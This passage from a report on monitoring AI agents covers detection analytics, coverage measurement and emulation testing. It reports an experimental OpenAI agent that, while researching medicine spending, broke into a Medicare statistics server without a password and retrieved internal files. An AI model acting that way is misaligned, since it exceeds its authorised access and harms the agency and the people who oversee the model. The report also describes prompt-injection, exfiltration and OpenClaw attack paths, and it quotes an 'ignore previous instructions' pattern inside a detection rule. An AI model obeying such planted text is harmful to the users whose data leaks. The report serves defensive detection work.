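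A company that investigates cloud and identity logs has an interest in calling them the missing layer, and other evidence suggests that these logs are not enough either. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop report warns that ordinary network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss prompt injections and unauthorised agent actions. Identity records would show that the buyer's token was used to open the contract, but not that the assistant was following instructions in the invoice.

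The workshop report gives another reason to save the full record at the time of the request. An investigator who reruns the request later may see the assistant ignore the hidden line and wrongly conclude that the invoice was harmless.

### Agents that a vendor hosts

Many firms would buy the office assistant as a service. The vendor then runs the harness, and the firm may have only the model, harness and host records that the vendor chooses to provide. The firm still has the logs of its own login system, mailboxes and file store.

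Suppose these records show the assistant's token opening message 7719 at 09:14:04 and contract 081 at 09:14:07, followed by an outside email at 09:14:09. The analyst can open message 7719 and find the hidden instruction, even though nobody logged the retrieved text. This won't work if the attacker also told the assistant to delete the message, or if the instruction was on a web page that has since changed.

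The firm has the most influence over the vendor before it signs the contract, so it should ask then whether it can export tool calls and retrieved text, how soon after an event they arrive, how long the vendor keeps them, and how quickly the vendor will report an incident. Participants in NIST's workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on notification and vendors' responsibilities. If the vendor can provide only a chat log, the firm should probably not let the assistant send external email without approval, because the firm would have little chance of explaining what went wrong.

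### Retention and cost

The texts the assistant reads need relatively little storage. If each of the 1,000,000 daily items contains 4 kilobytes of text, they total 4 gigabytes a day, or about 1 terabyte in a year of 250 working days. Logging the full input at every step would take more space, because an agent sends the model the whole text so far each time. If ten items arrive one at a time, the model reads the first item ten times and the last one once, so the log would hold 55 copies of items instead of 10, or 5.5 terabytes a year. The harness can avoid this by saving each item once and referring to it by number.

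It is harder to decide how long to keep the records. Mitiga's officer warns that with typical 90-day retention, the evidence can be gone before a victim hears about an incident. The article cites notification delays of 72 days, 84 days and roughly four months. Only the last is longer than 90 days, but a firm that learns of an incident on day 84 has less than a week to find and copy its logs.

A 2021 US government directive told agencies to retain large amounts of log data. Its replacement, issued in May 2026, says that keeping vast quantities without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). The current federal baseline is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, Help Net Security reports. CISA recommends expensive, fast storage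 only for logs that analysts search regularly, cheaper storage for the rest, and unalterable storage for evidence.

The office assistant's records of tool calls, sources, credentials and approvals are small and useful in searches, so they belong in fast storage for six months. The retrieved text can go to cheaper storage for a year, except for recent text that the firm's analytics use. CISA also cautions against letting an analytics platform hold the only copy of an event, because processing on the way in can remove details. In this case, it could remove the hidden characters an analyst is looking for.

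### Staff privacy

A complete log of the assistant's work is also a second copy of much of the firm's mail. It would include sick notes, complaints about managers and salary negotiations, and it would keep them after employees had deleted the originals. A thief who reached the log store could read much of the mail from 2,000 mailboxes without breaking into each one. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the logging in the October guidance with their privacy, data-minimisation and retention duties before an incident.

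Storing less text protects staff privacy but weakens investigations. If the firm keeps only a hash of each item, an analyst can confirm that the assistant read a known malicious invoice but can't discover an unknown one. A link to the original takes little space and leaves no copy behind when the original is deleted, but this also lets an attacker destroy the evidence by deleting the email.

One compromise is to save the full text of items from outside the firm and only a link for internal ones, since most planted instructions have to come from outside. The harness would need to treat a forwarded email as an outside item, or the text of an attack could go unsaved when a colleague forwards it. The firm can also encrypt the saved text, require two people to approve each release, and log who reads it. Most searches would then use only the tool calls and their sources, and an analyst would open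 an employee's mail only when those gave a reason to.

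## Detection analytics: rules, classifiers and behavioural baselines

Even if the harness saves every invoice the office assistant reads, nobody will notice a hidden line in one of them unless an analytic flags it. An analytic can match known wording, score text for signs of an attack, compare the assistant's behaviour with its past behaviour, or detect a suspicious sequence of events. Engineers who protect ordinary networks can start from ATT&CK, which now gives detection logic for nearly all of its techniques.

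### How ATT&CK links techniques to records

Before October 2025, most of ATT&CK's detection advice was descriptive text on each technique's page. Analysts read it, but engineers found it hard to use, according to Google Cloud Community's *From Text to Telemetry*. In version 18, MITRE replaced this text with detection strategies and analytics. *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (Kovacs, 2025) describes a detection strategy as a high-level approach to detecting a technique, and an analytic as the detection logic for a particular platform.

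MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX* explains how the entries connect. Each detection strategy belongs to one technique and typically refers to one to three analytics, one for each platform. Each analytic refers to data components, which are kinds of record, such as Process Creation. Each data component lists the logs that supply it, such as those from Sysmon, a monitoring tool for Windows, or auditd, a similar tool for Linux.

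For example, an intruder might scrape passwords from the memory of the Windows login process. The detection strategy might be to look for unexpected programs reading that memory. The Windows analytic would then use the data component Process Access to raise an alert when a program outside an approved list reads it. The team still has to write the list, since some antivirus products read that memory for legitimate reasons.

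Version 20 of the Enterprise matrix has 703 detection strategies, 1,770 analytics and 106 data components, according to MITRE. It has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so almost every one has a strategy, and each strategy has about 2.5 analytics on average. The small number of data components helps a team with a limited budget, because one kind of record can serve many analytics.

ATLAS doesn't appear to have an equivalent, since MITRE's technique entries in the July 2026 file have no field for detection. Where an entry links to an ATT&CK technique, a team can start from that technique's strategy. It should also check ATT&CK's new entries for direct and indirect prompt injection, which probably have strategies of their own. For most attacks on AI, though, the team has to build the chain itself. For the invoice attack, it might look like this:

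| Level | Entry for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Technique | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Detection strategy | Look for actions that follow outside text and that the employee's request doesn't explain |
| Analytic for the harness | Compare each tool call with the request and with the source of the text the assistant had read |
| Analytic for the mail server | Look for internal files sent to an outside address the employee has never used |
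| Data components | Retrieved text and its source, tool calls, outgoing mail |

The team also needs test cases, including harmless ones, because an analytic that flags the invoice attack isn't much use if it also flags every buyer who sends a supplier a contract.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule looks for particular words or characters in a record. One for the office assistant might be:

```
IF an item comes from outside the firm
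AND its text matches "ignore (all) previous instructions"
THEN alert
```

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open collection of more than 400 such rules for AI agents. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Cisco AI Defense both include a pack of them, according to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*. Each rule specifies the field to inspect, the pattern to look for, and examples that should and shouldn't trigger it. The sample rule in Socket's *agent-threat-rules*, a copy of the project's documentation, has nearly the same pattern as the one above. A request to ignore previous instructions and reveal the system prompt should trigger the sample rule, but a request to ignore a typo in a previous message should not.

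The project publishes its recall, the share of real attacks that an analytic flags, on many sets of test prompts. These are some of the results from May 2026:

| Test set | Attacks or samples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks found in public use, from garak | 650 | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| PINT | 850 | 63.2% |
| All attack families in garak | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% |
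| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% |

Garak is NVIDIA's tool for testing language models. Its wider test set includes encoded text and unusual characters, some of which ATR's rules are designed not to target. PromptBench and PromptInject are academic test sets. The ATR project attributes its zero scores on them to the paraphrased attacks they contain.

A pattern matches a string of characters, so an attacker can evade it by rewording an instruction while keeping the meaning that the model responds to. For example, "Disregard what you were told earlier" means the same as the sample rule's phrase but doesn't match it. If an engineer adds the new wording, the attacker can choose another. The hidden line in the invoice could also be a request for the latest contract, in words that a real supplier might use, with no mention of earlier instructions.

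A rule that passes its own tests may still do badly in an evaluation. Adam Lin, who maintains ATR, told Help Net Security that every rule in the evaluations that scored zero had passed its own tests. Rule authors usually have a particular wording in mind and tend to test wording close to it.

ATR's false-positive rates, the shares of harmless items that it flags, need even more careful interpretation than its recall. ATR records 0.0% for most test sets, but many of these contain only attacks, so there was nothing harmless to flag. Its internal benchmark of 498 skill files, which are packages of instructions for agents, gives 0.20%. That is about one file, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from near zero to about 1%, and it may differ for emails.

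Pattern rules are still worth having because they take little compute to run and are easy to explain and quick to write. In May, a Microsoft coding agent submitted four test cases for two newly published flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. ATR released two rules a little over two hours later, according to Socket. The rules matched only two of the four cases, but they provided some protection on the same day.

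### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be an attack. The team chooses a threshold for the score:

```
FOR each item from outside the firm
score = classifier(text of the item)
IF score > threshold
THEN alert
```

A classifier can recognise a new wording of an old attack, which is its main advantage over a pattern. However, developers often test a classifier on texts from the same collections used to train it, which can make it look better than it is.

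Fomin (2026) measured the effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He works for Zenity, which sells security for agents, so he has an interest in the result, but his method is easy to follow. He gathered 18 datasets with 105,000 samples and held out each dataset in turn, training classifiers on the other 17 and testing them on the one held out.

AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless text. Classifiers that read the internal state of the model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in an ordinary test and 0.912 on a dataset new to them. Across four models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

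The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. For example, the benchmark's business emails all came from the energy company Enron and were harmless, so a classifier could score well by treating anything that looked like an Enron email as safe. That shortcut would be dangerous for the office assistant, because its attackers send business emails.

A firm that rents its model usually can't inspect the model's internal state, so it would have to buy a classifier that reads only text. At the same false-positive rate, Fomin's classifiers did better than text-only detectors such as PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard on indirect injections and attacks on agents. Using the same rate makes the comparison fair, because any detector can raise its recall by flagging more harmless text. A firm that compares products only by recall could therefore choose one that flags most of its mail.

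*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) focuses on harmless text that looks dangerous. Shire and Kim tested seven detectors, including three they trained themselves. One scored above 0.98 on F1, a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1, but flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so this rate isn't an estimate for ordinary office mail. It may be closer to the rate for the firm's own security team, whose members write to each other about attacks.

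Shire and Kim found no threshold that gave any of their three detectors an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts. The best average false-positive rate was about 23%. When they trained one detector five times with different random starting points, the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A team therefore has to set the threshold again whenever a vendor retrains its classifier.

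Extra training on harmless but suspicious-looking examples removed almost all the false alarms on prompts that the researchers had written for the purpose, but left most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections. It is unclear whether examples from the firm's own mail would work better, but they seem worth trying.

Accuracy also varies with the kind of document. A simple word-based detector flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts, and a small neural one caught only 43.5% of attacks in texts about code. The firm should therefore test a classifier separately on contracts, invoices and technical mail, because it can do well on average and still do very badly on one of them.

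All of these tests used fixed attacks. Attackers who adapt to a defence lower the scores further. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences. The firm should treat a published recall figure as closer to a best case than a forecast.

### Ten hostile items in a million

Even a classifier that catches nearly every attack can produce mostly false alerts on the firm's mail. Suppose 10 of the assistant's 1,000,000 daily items are hostile, and the classifier has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Ten a day is far more than the dozen serious attempts a year in the earlier loss estimate because it includes crude messages that have almost no chance of working.

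It flags 9.8 of the 10 hostile items on an average day (0.98 × 10). It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is then:

Precision = real alerts / all alerts = 9.8 / (9.8 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If an analyst needs three minutes for each alert, reviewing a day's alerts would take 500 hours, a full day's work for more than 60 people. The team would soon stop reading the alerts.

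Better recall would hardly help. A perfect recall of 100% would add 0.2 real alerts a day and remove no false ones. The false-positive rate has far more influence, so it is useful to know how low it must be. For half the alerts to be real, the number of false alerts has to equal the number of real ones:

False-positive rate × harmless items = recall × hostile items

False-positive rate = (0.98 × 10) / 999,990 ≈ 0.00098%

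The classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless item in about 102,000, a rate roughly 1,000 times lower than 1%. The team would then get about 20 alerts a day. Shire and Kim cite earlier researchers who also argued that a detector in real use needs a very low false-positive rate because harmless traffic far outnumbers injections.

A rate this low is also hard to verify. To be reasonably confident that it is below one in 102,000, the firm would have to run the classifier on about 300,000 harmless items without a false alert. Shire and Kim's difficult set has 1,472 prompts and ATR's skill benchmark has 498 files, so both are too small for this test. The firm has enough mail for it, but someone would have to check whatever the classifier flagged.

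The result depends heavily on how common attacks are in the material. ATR's maintainers scanned 96,096 agent skills from public registries in April 2026. The rules flagged 1.35% of them, or about 1,300, and the project reports 751 as confirmed malware, so precision was at least 57.7%. At least 0.8% of the scanned skills were malicious, nearly 800 times the share of hostile items in the firm's mail. The same rules could therefore perform well on a registry but be almost useless on a mailbox. The scan could not measure recall because nobody had labelled the skills that the rules did not flag.

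The firm can reduce false alerts without a near-perfect classifier. It can raise an alert only when a second, different sign of an attack is present, or examine something much rarer than incoming text, such as what the assistant does after reading it.

### Baselines for each agent identity

A baseline is a record of normal behaviour for one identity. For the office assistant, that identity should be the assistant acting for a particular employee, because what is normal for a buyer may be strange for a payroll clerk. A single baseline for all 2,000 employees would be so broad that almost nothing would stand out.

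```
FOR the assistant acting for each employee
learn from the past 30 days:
    the tools it uses
    the outside addresses it writes to
    its highest number of calls in an hour
IF it uses a new tool with a new address
OR calls this hour > 5 × the highest number
THEN alert
```

A behavioural baseline doesn't depend on an attack's wording, so paraphrasing the attack doesn't help it evade detection. A baseline can also catch faults, such as the runaway accounting agent, whose 15,000 calls in less than an hour would have exceeded almost any baseline limit. Mandiant recommends alerts for sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens, which may indicate an injection or an attempt to overload the system. The invoice attack wouldn't trigger such an alert, though, because it needs only a few model calls of ordinary size.

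Employees often do new things in the course of ordinary work, and these can trigger alerts. If each of the 2,000 employees has the assistant write to one new outside address a month, an alert based only on new addresses would fire about 100 times per working day. The rule above also requires a new tool, which would sharply reduce the number of alerts but miss the invoice attack on any buyer who already sends mail through the assistant.

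Baselines also work poorly when staff or software change. A new employee has no history to compare against, and the history of an employee who moves to another department no longer reflects their work. A model update could change how the assistant uses its tools for all 2,000 people at once. If an attacker was already active during the 30 days of learning, the baseline records the attack as normal behaviour.

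Nobody seems to have published a good test of per-identity baselines for AI agents, so the firm can't look up a typical recall or false-positive rate. It would have to run the rule silently for a few weeks, count the alerts, and adjust the limits before asking analysts to respond to alerts.

### Sequences

A sequence analytic looks for several events in a particular order. One for the invoice attack might be:

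```
WITHIN one conversation
IF the assistant reads text from outside the firm
THEN makes a tool call that the request doesn't explain
THEN sends internal data to an outside destination
THEN alert
```

Mandiant similarly advises teams to look for illogical chains of tool use, such as an agent reading a database and immediately calling an external service. In some products that sequence would be normal, so the team has to know what each agent is for.

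The middle condition is the hardest to write. A simple version lists which tools each kind of request needs, so that a request to summarise an invoice may search the mailbox but not the contract folder. A more flexible version uses a second model to judge whether the tool calls fit the request. That model should be given the employee's words and the tool calls but not the retrieved text, which might contain instructions for it too. This protection is incomplete because an attacker may have chosen some of the words in a tool call, such as the body of an email.

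A sequence analytic's main advantage is that it examines far fewer events. The assistant sends about 1,000 outside emails a day, so a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 10 false alerts a day instead of 10,000. If the assistant follows the instructions in 5% of the 10 daily hostile items, or one every two days, and the analytic catches every case, about one alert in 20 would be real. That precision is still low, but one person can check ten or eleven alerts a day.

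However, the analytic responds only when an attack has at least partly worked, so it misses the hostile items that the assistant ignored, which the firm must count to estimate attempts. It can stop the theft if the harness runs the check before sending the email, but if the check runs on the logs afterwards, the contract has already been sent.

An attacker can break up the sequence by delaying the planted instruction or storing it in the assistant's memory. The analytic can trace the instruction only if the harness labels everything the assistant saves with its source. The analytic also has to treat fetching a web address, like sending an email, as a possible way for data to leave.

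Uber has tried a related approach on a large scale with ADR, a system that examines what an agent intended and did over a whole session. The documentation for its open-source release, *ADR*, describes two stages. The first quickly picks out suspicious sessions and aims to miss few attacks, and the second uses an AI agent to examine those sessions more thoroughly.

A second stage would raise the precision of the firm's alerts from 0.1% to about 9% if it wrongly kept 1% of the classifier's false alerts and had a recall of 98%. It would keep 100 of the 10,000 false alerts and 9.6 of the 9.8 real ones. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless email that the first stage flags is probably more likely than average to be flagged by the second.

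*ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) reports that Uber's system detected 67% of attacks in a benchmark of 302 tasks and raised no false alarms. On AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, it detected every prompt injection with three false alarms. Missing a third of the attacks in the first test is a weakness, but it may be a reasonable trade-off for alerts that analysts can trust.

Even if all 302 tasks had been harmless, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1% despite the absence of false alarms in the test. Uber's system processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, so a 1% rate would produce roughly 100 false alerts daily. Li and colleagues designed both the detector and the 302-task benchmark, so the AgentDojo result is more independent.

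### Code sent to an approved site

In a Mandiant red-team exercise reported by Help Net Security, an internal assistant sent sensitive code to a GitHub repository that the testers controlled. A simple destination rule would have missed the transfer, because GitHub was an approved domain. Help Net Security does not say which analytics the company was running, so what follows is a judgement about how each kind would probably have performed.

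A pattern rule might have caught the access token that the testers gave the assistant, regardless of the story they told. GitHub's tokens have a recognisable format, and employees have little reason to paste one into a conversation. A rule that matched the wording of the story would have worked poorly, since a real security tester might also tell the assistant that a test was authorised.

A text classifier might or might not have flagged the testers' messages. They persuaded the assistant with a false but ordinary-sounding explanation, and a classifier trained mainly on obvious commands to ignore instructions might have given it a low score. A classifier that had learned to flag any mention of security testing would have raised false alarms about the company's own testers.

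The assistant managed code repositories, so copying code and sending it to GitHub were part of its job. If the log recorded only the domain, the upload would have looked normal. A behavioural baseline could have shown that the assistant had never sent code to that account before, but only if the log recorded which account owned the repository.

A sequence analytic had the best chance of detecting this attack. The assistant received a new credential, copied internal repositories, and used the credential to send them to an account outside the company, and few legitimate tasks involve all three steps. But an analytic identical to the one for the invoice attack would have missed it, because its first condition requires text from outside the firm, and these instructions came through the conversation. The first condition should cover anything that can change the assistant's goal, including what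 its user types.

### The distillation campaigns against Claude

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but when a competitor does it without permission, it is a form of model extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

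That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. An employee at the example firm, who makes 50 requests a day, would reach that number in less than three weeks. Usage varied widely between accounts, however. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from hundreds of accounts, so those accounts averaged at least 3,400 each, and some may have looked unusual even on their own.

A single distillation prompt was hard to tell from ordinary use by its wording. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by complete reasoning. A paying customer might well ask for the same thing, so a pattern rule for it would flag honest users. An injection classifier would find nothing, because the prompt doesn't try to override any instructions. A baseline for each account would also fail if the account had been used only for distillation since it opened, because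 that would be its normal behaviour. The sequence for stolen data doesn't apply either, because the accounts received the answers they had asked for.

What stood out most was the connection between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, according to Anthropic. The volume, structure and narrow focus of the prompts also differed from normal use, but much of that became visible only when investigators looked at many accounts together. An analytic for a model provider might be:

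```
GROUP accounts that share a payment method or network address
IF the accounts in a group are active at the same times
AND send thousands of similar prompts on a few subjects
THEN alert
```

A behavioural baseline can cover a group of accounts instead of an individual one. An operator can avoid detection by using separate payment methods and mixing in other traffic. Anthropic describes one commercial proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customer requests.

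A group analytic can also flag the wrong people. The example firm might have 2,000 accounts on one payment method, all busy during office hours and all sending the same standing instructions with every request. It would look just like a distillation campaign on the first condition and on timing. The variety of its work should clear it, since employees ask about invoices, holidays and contracts rather than prompting for one narrow skill tens of thousands of times. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for its detection tools, so outsiders can't tell how often the tools get such cases wrong.

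The firm can apply the same idea to its own mail. An attacker who wants one contract may send slightly different invoices to 300 employees, and each will look like an isolated odd message. Grouping incoming mail by hidden text, sending service or the address named in an instruction could connect them. Hidden white text requesting a contract would also help distinguish these invoices from newsletters, which reach hundreds of people at once but rarely contain such text.

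## Measuring how much of the risk the monitoring covers

Once the example firm has several analytics running, its managers will want to know how much those analytics cover. Coverage includes both the share of relevant techniques that a team can detect and how well it detects them, but many teams report only the share.

### What a coloured matrix hides

Teams usually report coverage as a heatmap, a copy of the ATT&CK or ATLAS matrix in which they colour a cell green if they have at least one rule for that technique. If the firm's only rule for indirect prompt injection matches the phrase "ignore previous instructions", the cell is green, just as it would be with an excellent detector, even though the invoice attack gets past the rule.

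In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules in three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) as of October 2022. Each product had rules for 48% to 55% of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. Without the rules for low and medium risks, which analysts are less likely to prioritise, coverage fell to 25% or 26%. Roughly a tenth of techniques had only one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, a difference that a heatmap doesn't show.

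An entirely green matrix isn't a sensible target either. In the same study, 53 techniques had no rule in any of the three products, often for good reason. Some take place where the products can't monitor, such as on social media, and others are so hard to tell from normal activity that a rule would mostly raise false alarms. The firm should leave out techniques that can't apply to it, such as the theft of model weights it doesn't have. But it should keep those that apply but can't be monitored, because leaving them out would make the monitoring look better than it is.

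Buying a second product to fill the gaps may also add less coverage than the heatmap shows. Virkud and colleagues compared rules for 37 named threats, such as particular malware, and found that vendors sometimes put different technique labels on rules that detect the same behaviour. A cell that turns green with the second product could therefore represent behaviour the first product already detects under another label.

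### Implementation coverage and detection quality

In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026), who leads detection engineering at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, proposes two measures to replace the single colour. The first, implementation coverage, is the share of the known ways of carrying out a technique that the team's analytics can observe. An implementation is more specific than a technique but leaves out details such as the attacker's file names. For example, an intruder who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use PowerShell, edit the Registry directly or run schtasks.exe, and each leaves different records. If a technique has eight known implementations and the analytics can observe two, implementation coverage is 2/8.

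The second measure, detection quality, combines robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or alter the signal an analytic relies on. A file name is a weak signal because the attacker can change it in seconds. Precision is how well the signal separates attacks from harmless activity. The two often conflict. Anyone stealing data by email has to send an email, so outgoing email is a very robust signal, but it is imprecise because nearly all outgoing email is harmless.

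The Center has built a calculator that computes both measures from detection rules written in Sigma, an open format. It takes its precision values from a scoring dictionary of log fields, not from the share of alerts that prove true in a particular company. A rule could therefore score well and still produce many false alerts at a firm whose staff do something unusual every day. A language model helped to compile the list of implementations from ATT&CK's examples and a public collection of attack tests, so 8/8 would mean only that a team can see every implementation on the list. The fraction also gives rare and common implementations equal weight.

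A follow-up study on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage, according to a summary in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*.

The calculator's telemetry mappings are for Windows records, so it can't score the office assistant, but the firm can apply the same idea by hand. With its current tools, the assistant could send a contract out by emailing it or by fetching a web address that contains the contract's text. An analytic that monitors only email covers one of these two methods, so its implementation coverage for that technique is 1/2, however well it monitors email.

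### Two coverage figures for the office assistant

The table below gives invented recall figures and risk shares for five ATLAS techniques. The risk shares divide 100% of the firm's concern among the five, as a loss estimate might.

| Technique | Records needed | Analytic | Tested recall | Remaining gap | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Retrieved text and its source | Pattern rule for known phrases | 20% | Reworded instructions | 40% |
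| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Tool calls and outgoing mail | Sequence analytic for email | 70% | Data hidden in web addresses | 30% |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Memory writes and their source | None | 0% | Everything | 15% |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Tool calls and mail server records | Comparison of recipients | 90% | Harm other than an added recipient | 10% |
| Cost Harvesting | Calls and tokens for each key | Hourly limit | 80% | Slow theft | 5% |

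Four of the five techniques have an analytic, so counting cells gives a coverage of 80%. The weighted figure multiplies each technique's share of the risk by its recall and adds the results:

Weighted coverage = (0.40 × 0.20) + (0.30 × 0.70) + (0.15 × 0) + (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.80) = 42%

Most of the difference comes from recall, since the unweighted average of the five recall figures is 52%. The weights lower that average further because the firm's weakest rule is for its largest risk.

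The choice of figure affects what the team does next. Suppose it can either write a memory analytic with a recall of 50% or replace the pattern rule with one that catches 60% of injections. The memory analytic would raise the cell count to 100% and the weighted figure to 49.5%. The better injection analytic would leave the cell count at 80% but raise the weighted figure to 58%. A manager judged by the heatmap would probably choose the memory analytic.

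The 42% is imprecise. If the 70% recall for exfiltration comes from 14 detections in 20 tests, the true recall could plausibly be from 48% to 86%, and that uncertainty alone puts weighted coverage between about 35% and 47%. The figure also leaves out false alarms, so the team should count only analytics whose alerts somebody has time to read.

Adding up techniques also treats them as separate risks, though one attack can use several. The invoice attack needs both an injection and a way to send the contract out. If the two analytics miss attacks independently, the firm has a 76% chance of catching a complete invoice attack at one or both steps (1 − 0.8 × 0.3). Because this is higher than either analytic's recall, coverage is worth measuring for whole attacks as well as single techniques.

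### Where attack paths meet

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (MITRE, 2026) examines four ways researchers attacked the agent in January and February 2026 and maps the steps in one graph.

- On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, read stored passwords through them and took control of the container the agent ran in.
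- A day later, researchers showed that a hidden prompt in a downloadable skill could run any code they chose. The skill had more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
- On 1 February, a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, turn off user confirmation and run commands on the host machine.
- On 3 February, HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in the agent.

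The graph shows which techniques several paths share. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) uses the term "chokepoints" for the shared techniques that attackers rely on. The common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. An analytic that detects a shared technique can catch several attacks, including some that differ in every other step.

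Four attacks by researchers are too few to show what criminals do most often, and a shared technique isn't always a good one to monitor. Many attacks involve tool use, but so does most of an agent's normal work. Configuration changes look much more promising. At the example firm, engineers might change the assistant's settings ten times a month, so an analyst could check every change that wasn't part of a planned release. Prevention was also weakest against configuration changes, since MITRE still listed the mitigations for this technique as under investigation in February.

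The firm can draw a similar graph for its own assistant. An attack might start with a hidden line in an invoice or with an instruction that a web page plants in the assistant's memory, but either way it has to send the contract out through one of the assistant's tools. The sequence analytic for outgoing data is therefore a better place to start than a separate rule for each way in. Extending it to web addresses would close its largest gap on both paths.

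The assistant's memory records need work before anyone can write an analytic to detect planted memories. OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and skill output without marking where each came from. If the office assistant does this too, an analyst can't tell a planted memory from one an employee asked it to keep.

### Testing by emulation

The recall figures have to come from tests such as emulation, in which a team carries out a known attack on its own systems and checks whether its analytics detect it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes MITRE's first playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE wrote the supporting code for Ansible, a tool that runs scripted tasks on computers, so that testers can swap models. It plans to release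 the code publicly and add plugins for Caldera, its platform for automated attack emulation.

A scripted attack is useful mainly because the team can repeat it exactly. If an analytic caught an injection in May but misses it in June, something has changed, perhaps the model or the name of a log field. The attack also tests every step from the harness saving the text to an analyst opening the alert.

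Like a red-team exercise, this test can't show how often criminals will try the attack, and it doesn't measure how many harmless emails the analytic would flag. Recall is also likely to be higher against a fixed script than against an attacker who adapts. A chatbot scenario also leaves out much of what matters for the office assistant, which can search mailboxes and send information out.

The firm would need to add those parts itself, with a test mailbox, a decoy contract and an outside address that it controls. If the model usually resists injections, the later analytics have very little to detect. For example, if the assistant obeys 5% of test emails, the team has to send about 400 to get 20 attempted thefts. The team can work much more quickly by having the harness run the harmful tool calls from a script, as if the model had obeyed. This also lets the team measure the exfiltration analytic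 separately from the model's resistance.

Each test should also record how long detection took. An alert that reaches an analyst three weeks after the contract was emailed out shouldn't count the same as one that arrives in time to stop the email.

### Detection delay in the Medicare case

Incidents in 2026 show how long discovery can take, even for the companies that build the models. Detection delay is the time from an action until somebody recognises it as a problem. Notification delay is the time from then until the affected organisation hears about it. Press reports often give only the two delays combined.

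In June, OpenAI was running an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, the public statistics website for the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

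The agent got into the site on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found the incident during a review it began after the Hugging Face intrusion, and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the same total. Detecting the incident took up to 55 of those days, and notifying the agency took at least 29.

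The agency could have detected the intrusion itself but didn't. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intruder through its own alerts and announced the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible.

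OpenAI could find the June activity in August only because it had kept the records. In June, it had no analytic or person to pick this run out of billions. The company has since been searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The example firm can do the same on a much smaller scale by running each new analytic over its saved tool calls from the past six months.

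### Notification delay

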